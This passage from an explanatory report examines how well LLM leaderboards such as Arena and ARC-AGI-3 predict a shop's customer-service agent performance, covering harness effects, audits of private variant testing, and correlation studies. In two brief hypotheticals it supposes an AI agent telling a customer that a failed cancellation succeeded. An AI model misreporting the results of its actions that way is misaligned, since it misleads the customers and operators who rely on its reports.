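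The same ranking can still be very useful for drawing up the shortlist. When r is 0.85, a model that leads another by two standard deviations in the public scores has a 99% chance of being better on the application. For a lead of 0.2 standard deviations, the chance is 59%. Developers can therefore use a leaderboard to rule out most models with confidence, but it offers little help in choosing among the four that remain.

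The weak claim for leaderboards requires the shortlist to include the best model for the shop. Under the same assumptions, with 427 models and r at 0.85, that model has roughly a 60% chance of being in the public top four, about an 80% chance of being in the top ten, and a little over a 90% chance of being in the top twenty. Taking only the top three or four is therefore riskier than the high correlation suggests, although missing the best model matters little if another on the list is nearly as good. Leaderboards also list some models several times at different settings, so twenty entries may be only ten or twelve models.

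All of these figures depend on assumptions that real leaderboards satisfy only roughly:

- The relationship follows a straight line, and the scatter around it is as wide at the top as elsewhere. If all the leading models handle cancellations almost perfectly, the scatter shrinks, and the choice matters less.
- The scores are normally distributed. A leaderboard with hundreds of outdated models may not fit that description, and the top slice of a normal distribution isn't itself normal, so the 64% is approximate.
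- The team chose its shortlist by public score alone. If it also excluded expensive or slow models, the formula for r' no longer applies exactly.

Arena's text and coding rankings correlate at only 0.1 across the five models near the top of both. Range restriction may be the reason, although five models are too few to be sure.

Patel and colleagues propose that leaderboards should rank agents partly by how well their results hold up on new tasks. They would drop their criticism of current rankings if, for example, the original ranking had a correlation of at least 0.85 with rankings on new tasks. That threshold looks too lenient for a team with four candidates, since at 0.85 the final choice could still be wrong about a third of the time. Another of their tests is closer to the team's problem. It checks whether the top three agents drop out of the top five in at least 10% of trials when the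 tasks change.

### A score belongs to a model and its harness

So far, the argument has treated a score as a property of a model, but every score comes from a model running in some harness. For model m in harness h, one can write

score = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh

where μ is the overall average, α_m is the effect of the model, β_h is the effect of the harness, and γ_mh is the extra effect of that particular combination. When two models run in the same harness, β_h is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. If a better harness simply added ten points to every model, rankings would carry over from one harness to another without any trouble. The trouble comes from γ, because some models gain much more than others from the same change.

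The gains differed sharply on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. A score of 100% means completing every level with no more actions than a human baseline. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tests models in the same standard harness and also in a "provider adapter", which lets a model use its own company's memory-management features. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

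| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not label the harness, but a score so far above the standard one presumably came from the adapter. If so, the two leading models change places when only the harness changes. Fable 5.2 leads by 10.9 points in the standard harness and trails by 2.3 points with the adapter. Gemini 4 Argon is more than 30 points behind Fable 5.2 in the standard harness but almost level with it when both use the adapter.

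OpenAI had explained much of the difference in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same benchmark. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues then had the model write each game's rules as a program and test them against what happened. The score reached 95.35% with the same model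 weights. They reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which inflated the score somewhat but can hardly account for a gain of 82 points over the original 13.3%.

Both the model and the adapter affect the score. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% in the standard harness, so the newer model scored about 55 points higher without the adapter. The Next Web's headline about the 99.9% result, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, leaves out this gain. Comparing 99.9% with 7.8% would instead attribute all of the improvement to the model.

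The harness can change which settings are worth paying for. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, scores in the standard harness ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. The maximum setting cost the least in both harnesses, so a team that chose a lower one to save money would have paid more and, in the standard harness, got a worse result.

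ARC Prize defends using both harnesses because the standard one compares models under equal and minimal conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the features its provider designed for it. OpenAI recommends evaluating models with the settings it uses in its own products, which is reasonable advice for its customers and also raises its scores. The shop needs to know how each model performs in the shop's own harness. Its agent makes only a few tool calls per customer, so losing old messages would matter much less than in a long game, and the gaps between harnesses would probably be smaller. But the shop has its own sources of γ. If the warehouse software reports a failed cancellation with an unexplained code, one model may check what happened, while another may tell the customer that the cancellation succeeded.

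Prompt wording also complicates switching models. Engineers usually adjust their prompt over months to correct the current model's faults. A new model run on that prompt starts at a disadvantage, so a fair trial includes time to adapt the prompt to each candidate.

### Costs and errors that a model ranking leaves out

Even a perfect prediction of how many cancellations each model gets right would not be enough to choose between them, because some mistakes do more harm than others. *Utility Is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) criticises language-technology leaderboards on similar grounds. Patel and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that a model's rank reflects what a particular user values only by accident.

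Suppose the shop tries two models on 1,000 requests. When the agent is unsure, it passes the customer to a staff member, which costs $4. Cancelling the wrong order costs $60 in refunds, postage and lost goodwill.

| Outcome | Model A | Model B | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cancellation | 970 | 940 | $0 |
| Handed to staff | 20 | 59 | $4 |
| Wrong order cancelled | 10 | 1 | $60 |
| Total cost | $680 | $296 | |

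Model A would rank higher on accuracy, but its mistakes cost the shop more than twice as much as the other model's. It becomes the better choice only if a wrong cancellation costs less than about $17. That might be true for a bookshop that can easily reinstate an order, but a wrong cancellation would cost a pharmacy far more. The two businesses could therefore be right to choose different models even if they used the same software and received the same messages.

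Some requirements are left out of this calculation because the business won't trade them off. The shop may refuse any model that reveals one customer's address to another, however rarely, or any that takes more than ten seconds to reply. It may also have a fixed budget per conversation. A team can use published prices and speeds as a rough filter before testing, but no published figure shows how a model performs on the team's own data. If two jackets in the catalogue have almost identical names, how often the agent cancels the wrong one may depend on how well the model tells them apart, and only the shop has the orders needed to test that.

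## Audits of Arena's rankings and Arena's replies

A company that uses Arena's text ranking assumes that each score belongs to a model it can buy, and that the provider didn't choose that score from several lower ones. In April 2025, a group of researchers challenged both assumptions. Arena disputed much of what they wrote, but outsiders can check a good deal of the argument with simple arithmetic.

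*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena had published most of these records or shared them with providers, but it leaves out battles that involve unreleased models. To identify unreleased models, the researchers collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were. Arena discards votes from such conversations, so the questions didn't affect the ranking. The answers are imperfect evidence, because one model, code-named "raspberry", usually declined to identify itself but named Amazon as its maker three times.

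Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models did. Cohere also had a commercial reason to question the ranking. The Logic reported that Cohere's latest model, Command A, ranked 19th, and that Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst had previously said the test doesn't show whether models suit businesses. Singh and colleagues disclose Cohere's submissions to Arena. Outsiders can check many of their figures against public data, but the counts of private models depend on data the team collected itself.

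### Picking the best of many private scores

Arena lets providers test unreleased models under code names. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had 27 private models in the main arena and another 16 in the arena for images in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had ten private models in the first quarter of 2025 and Amazon had seven. A provider could look at all its scores and publish only the best.

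Singh and colleagues argue that this inflates the ranking, and in a simulation they found that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that this number came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. Arena's own estimate of the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes up variants that might come first because of lucky votes with those that users really prefer. Arena sees no problem with the second kind, because a benchmark is supposed to help people find the best model.

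In an appendix to the revised paper, Singh and colleagues report that a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. They estimate that if a provider tests 50 identical copies of a model, the best score will be 18 points too high. If the 50 versions truly differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, they estimate a gain of 56 points.

Both estimates are a little high, because the formula behind them, σ√(2 ln N), is an upper bound. The largest of 50 normally distributed scores lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. One can also separate the luck from the real difference:

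real advantage of the winner = 2.25 × σ_true² / √(σ_true² + σ_noise²)

With a true spread of 20 points and noise of 6.3, this gives 43 points.

| 50 variants with 3,000 votes each | Best score above the average variant | Real advantage | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 14 points | 0 | 14 |
| True spread of 20 points | 47 points | 43 | 4 |

The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck are therefore close, at 11 and 14 points. Arena is also right that the 100-point figure comes from a simulation, not a measurement. It requires a spread of about 65 points among variants of one model, and the paper is inconsistent about it, since the appendix gives the result of the same simulation as 50 points for 20 variants. But in the more realistic case, most of the gain comes from choosing a variant that Arena's voters really do prefer, so new votes would not remove it. A provider that enters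 a single model gets none of that gain.

Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the live site in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the researchers had left out the confidence intervals, which were about ±27 and ±20 points and overlapped. The gap is about one standard error of the difference, so a gap of this size is normal by chance. This doesn't refute the charge that a provider with two entries can keep the luckier one, but it does mean that the order of the four models in between was just as uncertain. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

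The evidence is less clear on whether Arena favoured the big companies. Arena pointed out that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that since January 2025 it had tested nine such models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Some of the Cohere models were part of Singh and colleagues' own experiment. Arena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that every provider may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy hadn't made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories.

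### Unequal data and models that stop appearing

Every battle sends a real user's prompt to two models, and their providers can learn from it. Singh and colleagues used each company's share of battles to estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data, Google 19.2%, and 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, a combined 29.7%. A company that serves its model through its own interface sees every prompt the model receives, while one whose model runs on a third party's computers may have to ask Arena for a 20% sample.

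Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% of its battles, not 8.8%, which it understood to be the researchers' claim. The dispute is mostly about definitions. The 8.8% figure counted only fully open-source models, not open-weight ones such as Llama and Gemma. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. The dispute doesn't change the estimate that two companies received about two fifths of the data.

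The evidence on how often each model appears is weaker. Singh and colleagues reported that a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the startup Reka. But OpenAI's figure comes from a single day's sample of 100 battles. Picking the highest of many small daily samples overstates the usual rate, just as picking the best of many private scores overstates a model's ability. Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

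Singh and colleagues' third charge was that Arena had stopped showing many models without listing them as retired, which they call "silent deprecation". Between 3 March and 23 April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. They say this hit open models hardest, though the difference is modest. By their count, Arena had retired about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones.

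Retiring old models can change the rankings of those that remain, because Arena's ratings link models through shared opponents. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths depended on the type of task. For example, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one type and 20% of the time on the other. When they removed D halfway through, just as the mix of tasks was changing, the final order of the models changed. Arena's real mix of prompts has also changed, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The simulation shows that retiring models can distort a ranking, but no one has shown that this distorted Arena's top ranks. Arena agreed that it should mark retired models clearly.

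### Training a model on Arena's prompts

For a product team, the most important part of the audit is an experiment on the effect of training on Arena's data. Singh and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter base model from the family behind Cohere's Command models and trained three versions of it for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles (0%, 30% or 70%). The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code.

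They then tested the three versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's users had written. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, as a test unrelated to Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
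| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled. If human voters had agreed with the judge, the model would have gained about 200 points on Arena's scale, three quarters of them from the first 30% of Arena data. Accuracy on MMLU fell slightly, but the version with the most Arena data did better than the one in the middle, so it is safer to conclude that the training didn't help than that it did harm. The researchers didn't try to tune the training for a better result, and they believe large providers have five to ten times as much Arena data as they used.

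LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a static test with an LLM judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself. That objection is correct. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation across existing models might not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompt. Such training probably also improves scores with live voters, since Arena says in its current policy that it shares conversation data with providers to help them improve their models, but the size of that gain is unknown.

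Part of the gain could also carry over to new prompts on Arena because users repeat prompts. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. Arena has limited the influence of common prompts since July 2025, which should reduce this advantage.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to Arena and don't generalise. MMLU is too narrow a test to establish that. It is a multiple-choice exam, so practice at answering chat messages is unlikely to help much with it, though the same practice might well help a model answer the shop's customers. A test of conversations from outside Arena would have been more informative, and a test of tool calls more informative still. The experiment does establish that a provider can make a model look much better on Arena's kind of prompt without changing its performance on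 another respected test.

Singh and colleagues have kept to their main findings. They presented *The Leaderboard Illusion* at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and again reported the private testing, the unequal access to data and the training experiment. The conference abstract repeats the main figures but no longer names the companies.

### The Llama 4 Maverick that nobody could download

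Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 gave a much simpler reason to distrust a rank. Llama 4 Maverick entered Arena's ranking in second place, but 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the version Meta entered was slightly different from the one it released and was "optimized for conversationality".

A developer who chose Maverick for its rank would have downloaded a model that Arena's voters hadn't judged. Better statistics couldn't have helped, because the votes were genuine and the experimental version's ranking may well have been accurate. Testing on the developer's own examples would have avoided the problem, because only the released model was available to test.

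*The Trust Paradox* (2026) interviewed eight computer-science researchers about leaderboards, and one brought up the Llama 4 incident. All eight were sceptical of leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide.

### What the 2026 policy changed

The Maverick episode would clearly violate Arena's present rules, which its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* set out on 30 April 2026. A provider that wants a score on the leaderboard before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also commit publicly to releasing the model within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena takes the score down until it has retested the model.

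To account for luck, the policy also has Arena mark a model's score as preliminary if the provider tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until the released model has collected enough new votes. In its 2025 reply, Arena had promised this label only when a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, and had required 2,000 new votes to remove it. The new rule covers every model tested anonymously before release, but has no stated vote threshold.

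The number of new votes matters if the old votes stay in the calculation. Suppose a model had 3,000 votes before its release and luck had raised its score by 14 points. After 2,000 new votes, the old ones would still make up 60% of the total, and about 8 of those points would remain. After 40,000 new votes, about 1 point would remain. A team can therefore largely ignore luck in an established model's score, but has more reason for caution in the weeks after a launch.

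The new policy adopts one of the five main recommendations that Singh and colleagues made.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants permanently | Arena gives the results of private tests to the provider, which may also withdraw an unreleased model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Providers may test multiple variants, as far as Arena's system allows |
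| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena decides on grounds such as age, price and score |
| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances for public models, with more battles for new and leading ones |
| List all retired models publicly | Adopted |

Every battle must now include at least one public model, but up to 80% of battles can still include an unreleased one. So providers can still test dozens of variants, receive the conversations, and release whichever variant voters like best. Leaderboard readers can't see how many variants a provider discarded.

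### Close ranks and small numbers of votes

The disputes over 11 or 17 points matter because the top models are close together. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many votes would have to be removed to change which model ranks first. Because trying every combination would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the votes with the largest effect in one direction, and recomputed the ranking to confirm that it had changed.

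In an older set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes moved GPT-4-0125-preview out of first place and put GPT-4-1106-preview, an earlier version of the same model, on top. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets strongly affect a rating because they are very unlikely under the statistical model. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

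| Source of the results | Removals needed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena, web search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench, the most robust in the table, has 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. It also covered only six models, so the gaps between their scores were probably wider.

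The finding is less alarming than it sounds, because the two models were practically tied and nobody loses exactly the two most damaging votes by accident. For a model with 43,000 votes, today's average in the text ranking, removing one very surprising loss would raise its rating by only about 0.016 points, and removing a hundred would raise it by less than two. This kind of fragility therefore threatens a one-point lead but not a 30-point one, and a one-point lead gives a team no reason to prefer the first model to the second. Deliberate manipulation is a more serious threat. Huang and colleagues cite work by Rui Min and others in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million changed the top ranks.

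Small gaps are also common on leaderboards that don't use votes. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average on six fixed benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to pass an ordinary statistical test, even assuming that nobody had tested hidden variants.

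Hidden variants could affect the few leads that did pass. Yang and Chen calculated how many a provider could have tried before its lead stopped being convincing. The number depends on how similar the variants are, because models that fail on the same questions give a provider fewer independent chances of a lucky score. In their examples, 27 related variants were equivalent to somewhere between 5 and 19 unrelated ones. If the variants were moderately similar (a correlation of at least 0.56 between any two variants' scores), the lead of the top model in their main dataset would remain convincing under their strictest method with eight hidden variants, but not with 27. They have no evidence that its provider tested any hidden variants. They recommend that leaderboard operators ask providers how many candidates they tried and when they finalized the list, so that readers can make the correction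 themselves.

### Who pays for the evaluations

Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to its chief executive. The companies that Arena ranks are among those with the most to gain from knowing what its voters like. One researcher interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* worried that people who run leaderboards, in general, may have conflicts of interest. The ranked companies have even more money at stake. The programmer Simon Willison observed that investors now use these scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

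The 2025 audit contains no evidence that payment buys a better rank, but it came before the paid service. Arena has a strong reason to protect the ranking, since few companies would pay for evaluations that nobody trusted. The more plausible risk is that Arena will be reluctant to adopt rules its customers dislike. A strict limit on private variants or a public record of every discarded score would make the ranking easier to trust, but it would make Arena less useful to a provider preparing a launch. Outsiders can check the calculation with Arena's published code and votes, but they can't check the private battles, where Arena's incentive to please customers is strongest.

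### A distorted ranking and an accurate ranking of something else

A ranking is distorted if it does not match what Arena's own voters prefer among the available models. This can happen because of lucky scores, planted votes, or ranking a version of a model that differs from the released one. Arena can correct these distortions with more votes, better filters and stricter rules, and has corrected some since 2025.

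A ranking can also accurately measure a preference that the shop doesn't share. In the example of 50 variants, the provider releases one that is 43 points better with Arena's voters than the average variant, or about 2.1 standard deviations. The shop's expected gain in correct cancellations is 2.1r standard deviations, where r is the correlation between Arena's preferences and correct cancellations among those variants. The expected gain is about 0.4 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.2, and zero if there is no correlation.

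The correlation is probably much lower among variants of one model than across a whole leaderboard. Differences in general ability are the main reason to expect a public ranking to carry over to an application, and variants of one model share most of their general ability. They differ mostly in tone, length and willingness to please. The correlation could even be negative if the variant that visitors find most agreeable is also the most likely to wrongly assure a customer that her jacket order is cancelled.

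## Correlation studies: do rankings hold from one test to another?

To measure how well a public ranking predicts results in one application, a researcher would have to rank many models by their results in that application and compare that ranking with the public one. This is expensive, so most researchers use a second test as a stand-in for the application. They rank the same models on both tests and compute the rank correlation.

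Some studies report Kendall's tau instead of Spearman's rho. Tau is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.52 means the rankings agree on 76% of pairs, since (1 + 0.52)/2 = 0.76. Tau is usually closer to zero than rho. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.52 corresponds to a rho of about 0.71.

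### Unequal preparation for the same test

The best evidence that rankings carry over comes from studies of many benchmarks at once. Several groups, including Ruan and others (2024), studied tables of models' scores across benchmarks and found that a few underlying factors could nearly reproduce the scores. One factor dominated, and it rose with the computing power used to train the models. The other factors were too large to ignore, and their meaning was unclear.

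Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, suspected that the extra factors came partly from unequal preparation. A model trained on a certain kind of question will do well on it, even if another model would do better after the same training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They distinguish it from contamination and don't consider it misconduct, because the developer uses knowledge about the kind of task, not the test items themselves. It still distorts comparisons between models.

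To remove the difference, Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same preparation by training it on each benchmark's own training set before testing it. They used 61 open models from six families and 24 benchmarks, each with at least 1,000 training examples. For each of the 1,464 combinations, they kept the version that did best on separate validation questions and scored it on the test set. They then compared the rankings of the tuned models with those of the untuned originals.

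| Benchmarks compared | Tau before tuning | Tau after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs, on average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Natural Questions Open with the other 23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Language understanding with natural science | 0.33 | 0.71 |

After tuning, agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs, and a single factor accounted for 86% of the variance in scores, or 93% within one model family. Before tuning, the two mathematics benchmarks agreed with each other no better than they did with question answering, so choosing a public benchmark by its stated subject would not have helped much.

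*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement on the same two mathematics benchmarks, using a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training set. *Leaderboard Incentives* adds a theoretical argument for tuning models before testing them. It models developers as players choosing how to prepare for a benchmark, and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. If every model first receives the same tuning, there is exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

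These results are encouraging for a team that plans to train an open model on its own examples. If the shop had a few thousand past cancellations to train on, the model that ranked best after tuning on other tasks would probably be a good starting point. A team that uses a provider's model without tuning it has to rely on rankings of untuned models, which agreed on only about three pairs in four. The experiment didn't test whether adapting prompts to a model, as engineers do, has the same effect as training it.

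The wide range of models also helped the rankings hold from one test to another. The models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and included GPT-2 from 2019. A product team's shortlist covers a much narrower range.

### One winner on every test

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) reports an even more consistent result with eight small open models. The researchers ran four English tests of written answers and a fifth in Arabic, Polish, Ukrainian and Chinese. They also estimated the rating each model would have had on Arena. Qwen3.5-9B came first every time. On the English test AlpacaEval, the whole order matched the estimated Arena ratings except for one tie.

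The Arena ratings in this comparison are simulated. Lushtaku and colleagues took 1,000 battles that Arena had published, generated the new model's answers and had an LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, choose the winners. The same judge scored all the other tests, so any preference it had would have pushed all the rankings in the same direction. The models' estimated ratings were also far apart, ranging from 357 to 1,103. Qwen3.5-9B led the runner-up by 217 points, which corresponds to winning about 78% of votes.

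Another part of the study used real votes and much more closely matched models. Lushtaku and colleagues took the 20 models with the most battles in a recent Arena dataset and compared several judges' rankings of them with the human voters' ranking. For judges that were general-purpose models, the correlation was between 0.67 and 0.78, with 95% intervals from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. They attribute the higher correlations in earlier work to less evenly matched models, an effect that the theory of range restriction predicts.

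Two tests of the same task can agree very closely even without such a wide gap. *SHELF* (2026) ranks 24 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can compare it with other texts. On sorting texts by subject, the rankings from two collections of real texts had a correlation of 0.958. Rankings from a synthetic collection agreed with both, but less closely. Embedding models don't write answers or call tools, so this result is weak evidence about chat models, but it suggests how high a correlation can be when only the documents change.

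### Four commonsense benchmarks and eight related tasks

Gevers and Daelemans tested tasks that are less alike. They asked whether scores on common-sense benchmarks predict how well a model understands what people mean, believe and intend. Many applications depend on that understanding. For example, a customer who writes "the jacket I ordered is the wrong size" may want to cancel the order, exchange the jacket or just complain.

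They evaluated 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on four well-known benchmarks:

- WinoGrande, which asks whom or what an ambiguous word refers to
- HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday situation continues
- Social IQA, which covers intentions and reactions
- Physical IQA, which covers the use of objects

They also used a cleaned-up or paraphrased version of each. The outcome was accuracy on eight smaller tasks, on topics such as sarcasm, false beliefs, indirect requests and the order of events in a dialogue.

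Averaged over the eight tasks, the correlations between benchmark and task rankings were 0.25–0.38 for the original benchmarks and their revisions. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by 5.7–6.3 places on average. With macro-F1, which gives every answer category equal weight, the correlations fell to 0.08–0.21 and the average difference rose to 6.4–7.3 places. Shuffling 23 models at random would move each one (23² - 1)/(3 × 23) = 7.7 places on average, so the benchmarks did only slightly better than a shuffle. Typically about one of a benchmark's top three models was also in a task's top three, and sometimes none was.

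The correlations behind these averages varied widely between tasks. WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, in which a model has to work out what someone wrongly thinks. TRIP, a task on physical events, was also fairly predictable. But no benchmark had a reliable positive correlation with indirect requests, and several correlated negatively with implicature, the task of recognising what a speaker implies. These last two are probably the closest to the shop's work.

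Cleaning up the benchmarks didn't make them better predictors. Three of the four revisions ranked the models much as the originals had. The fourth, WinoWhat, changed the order, but its correlation with false beliefs was only 0.35, far below the original's. Subject labels didn't help much either, since benchmarks overall predicted performance on tasks in their own area less well than on tasks in other areas.

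Gevers and Daelemans tested whether the benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability by adjusting for model size, model family and scores on three tests of grammar and academic knowledge. After this adjustment and a correction for the number of comparisons, no correlation remained statistically significant. But with only 23 models, such an analysis could easily miss a real effect.

They therefore also fitted a prediction formula to five model families and applied it to the sixth. They measured success by R², the share of the variation between models that a prediction explains, which is negative when the prediction is worse than using the average. For false beliefs, size and the three control tests alone gave an R² of -0.28, and adding the commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. For TRIP, it rose from 0.04 to 0.45. For sarcasm and for CEI, a task on pragmatic reasoning, it was negative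 whichever scores they used. So the benchmarks add some information, but only for some tasks, and a team couldn't have known in advance which ones.

Part of the poor agreement is probably noise, because the outcome tasks are small. CEI has 31 examples and the largest task has about 200. At 50% accuracy, 31 examples give a standard error of 9 percentage points. If the models' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 points, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.37.

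The models are also old, released between 2022 and 2024, and they didn't write answers. Instead, Gevers and Daelemans computed the probability each model assigned to each given option and took the most probable as its choice. This method treats all models alike, but it doesn't test whether they can follow instructions and produce a usable reply. Current models that write out their reasoning might give different correlations, but the study can't show whether these would be higher or lower.

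### A contest with hidden scenarios

The CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge was a contest for agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios and resubmit up to 50 times. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios with kinds of equipment the teams hadn't seen. Of the 149 registered teams, 24 named teams got a public score above zero.

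*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares the challenge's public and hidden scores. The challenge had a planning track, in which teams wrote the prompts that break a job into steps, and an execution track, in which they wrote the code that carries out a fixed plan.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 |
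| Mean public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Mean hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.69 | -0.13 |
| Largest change in rank | 8 places | 9 places |

In the execution track, the public leader fell from 72.7 points to 45.5 on the hidden test, while two teams rose from 45.5 to 63.6. Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores gave no information about hidden performance, but 13 entries are too few to support that conclusion. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, which shares two authors with the contest analysis, Patel and colleagues report a 95% interval of roughly -0.64 to 0.45 for the correlation between public and hidden scores and call the result only suggestive.

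The small size of the test explains much of the uncertainty. Each of the 11 scenarios is worth 9.1 points, so the leader's fall means it solved three fewer. An agent that succeeds in 55% of all such scenarios would have a standard error of 15 points on a sample of 11. The 13 execution entries had only five different public scores. Under these conditions, even two perfectly valid tests would often rank the entries differently.

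The 11.3-point drop in planning is easier to interpret, although it has at least two possible causes. Choosing the best of up to 50 attempts favours lucky scores, and planning for unfamiliar equipment may be harder. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the organisers also chose the best execution entries, whose scores fell by only 1.4 points.

Everyone in the contest had to use the same model, Llama-3-70B. The correlations therefore show whether a ranking of prompts and code holds from one test to another, but they aren't direct evidence about rankings of models. They are more relevant to an engineer who has improved a prompt on a few familiar cases and wonders whether it will help with new ones.

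The contest's final ranking also depended on a scaling error. The organisers meant a measure of semantic similarity to count for 10% of each track's score, but they recorded it from 0 to 1 and the other parts from 0 to 100, so it could add at most a tenth of a point. Correcting the scale would swap first and second place. When the researchers tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, the official winner came first in 44% of them.

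### Rankings of models and rankings of whole agents

Exgentic, an open evaluation system, runs several agents, each with several models, on six existing benchmarks that cover coding, customer service, technical support, personal assistance and research. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports that Bandel and others (2026) found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 for pairs of these benchmarks. Bandel and others concluded that current agents are optimised for particular kinds of task and don't generalise robustly.

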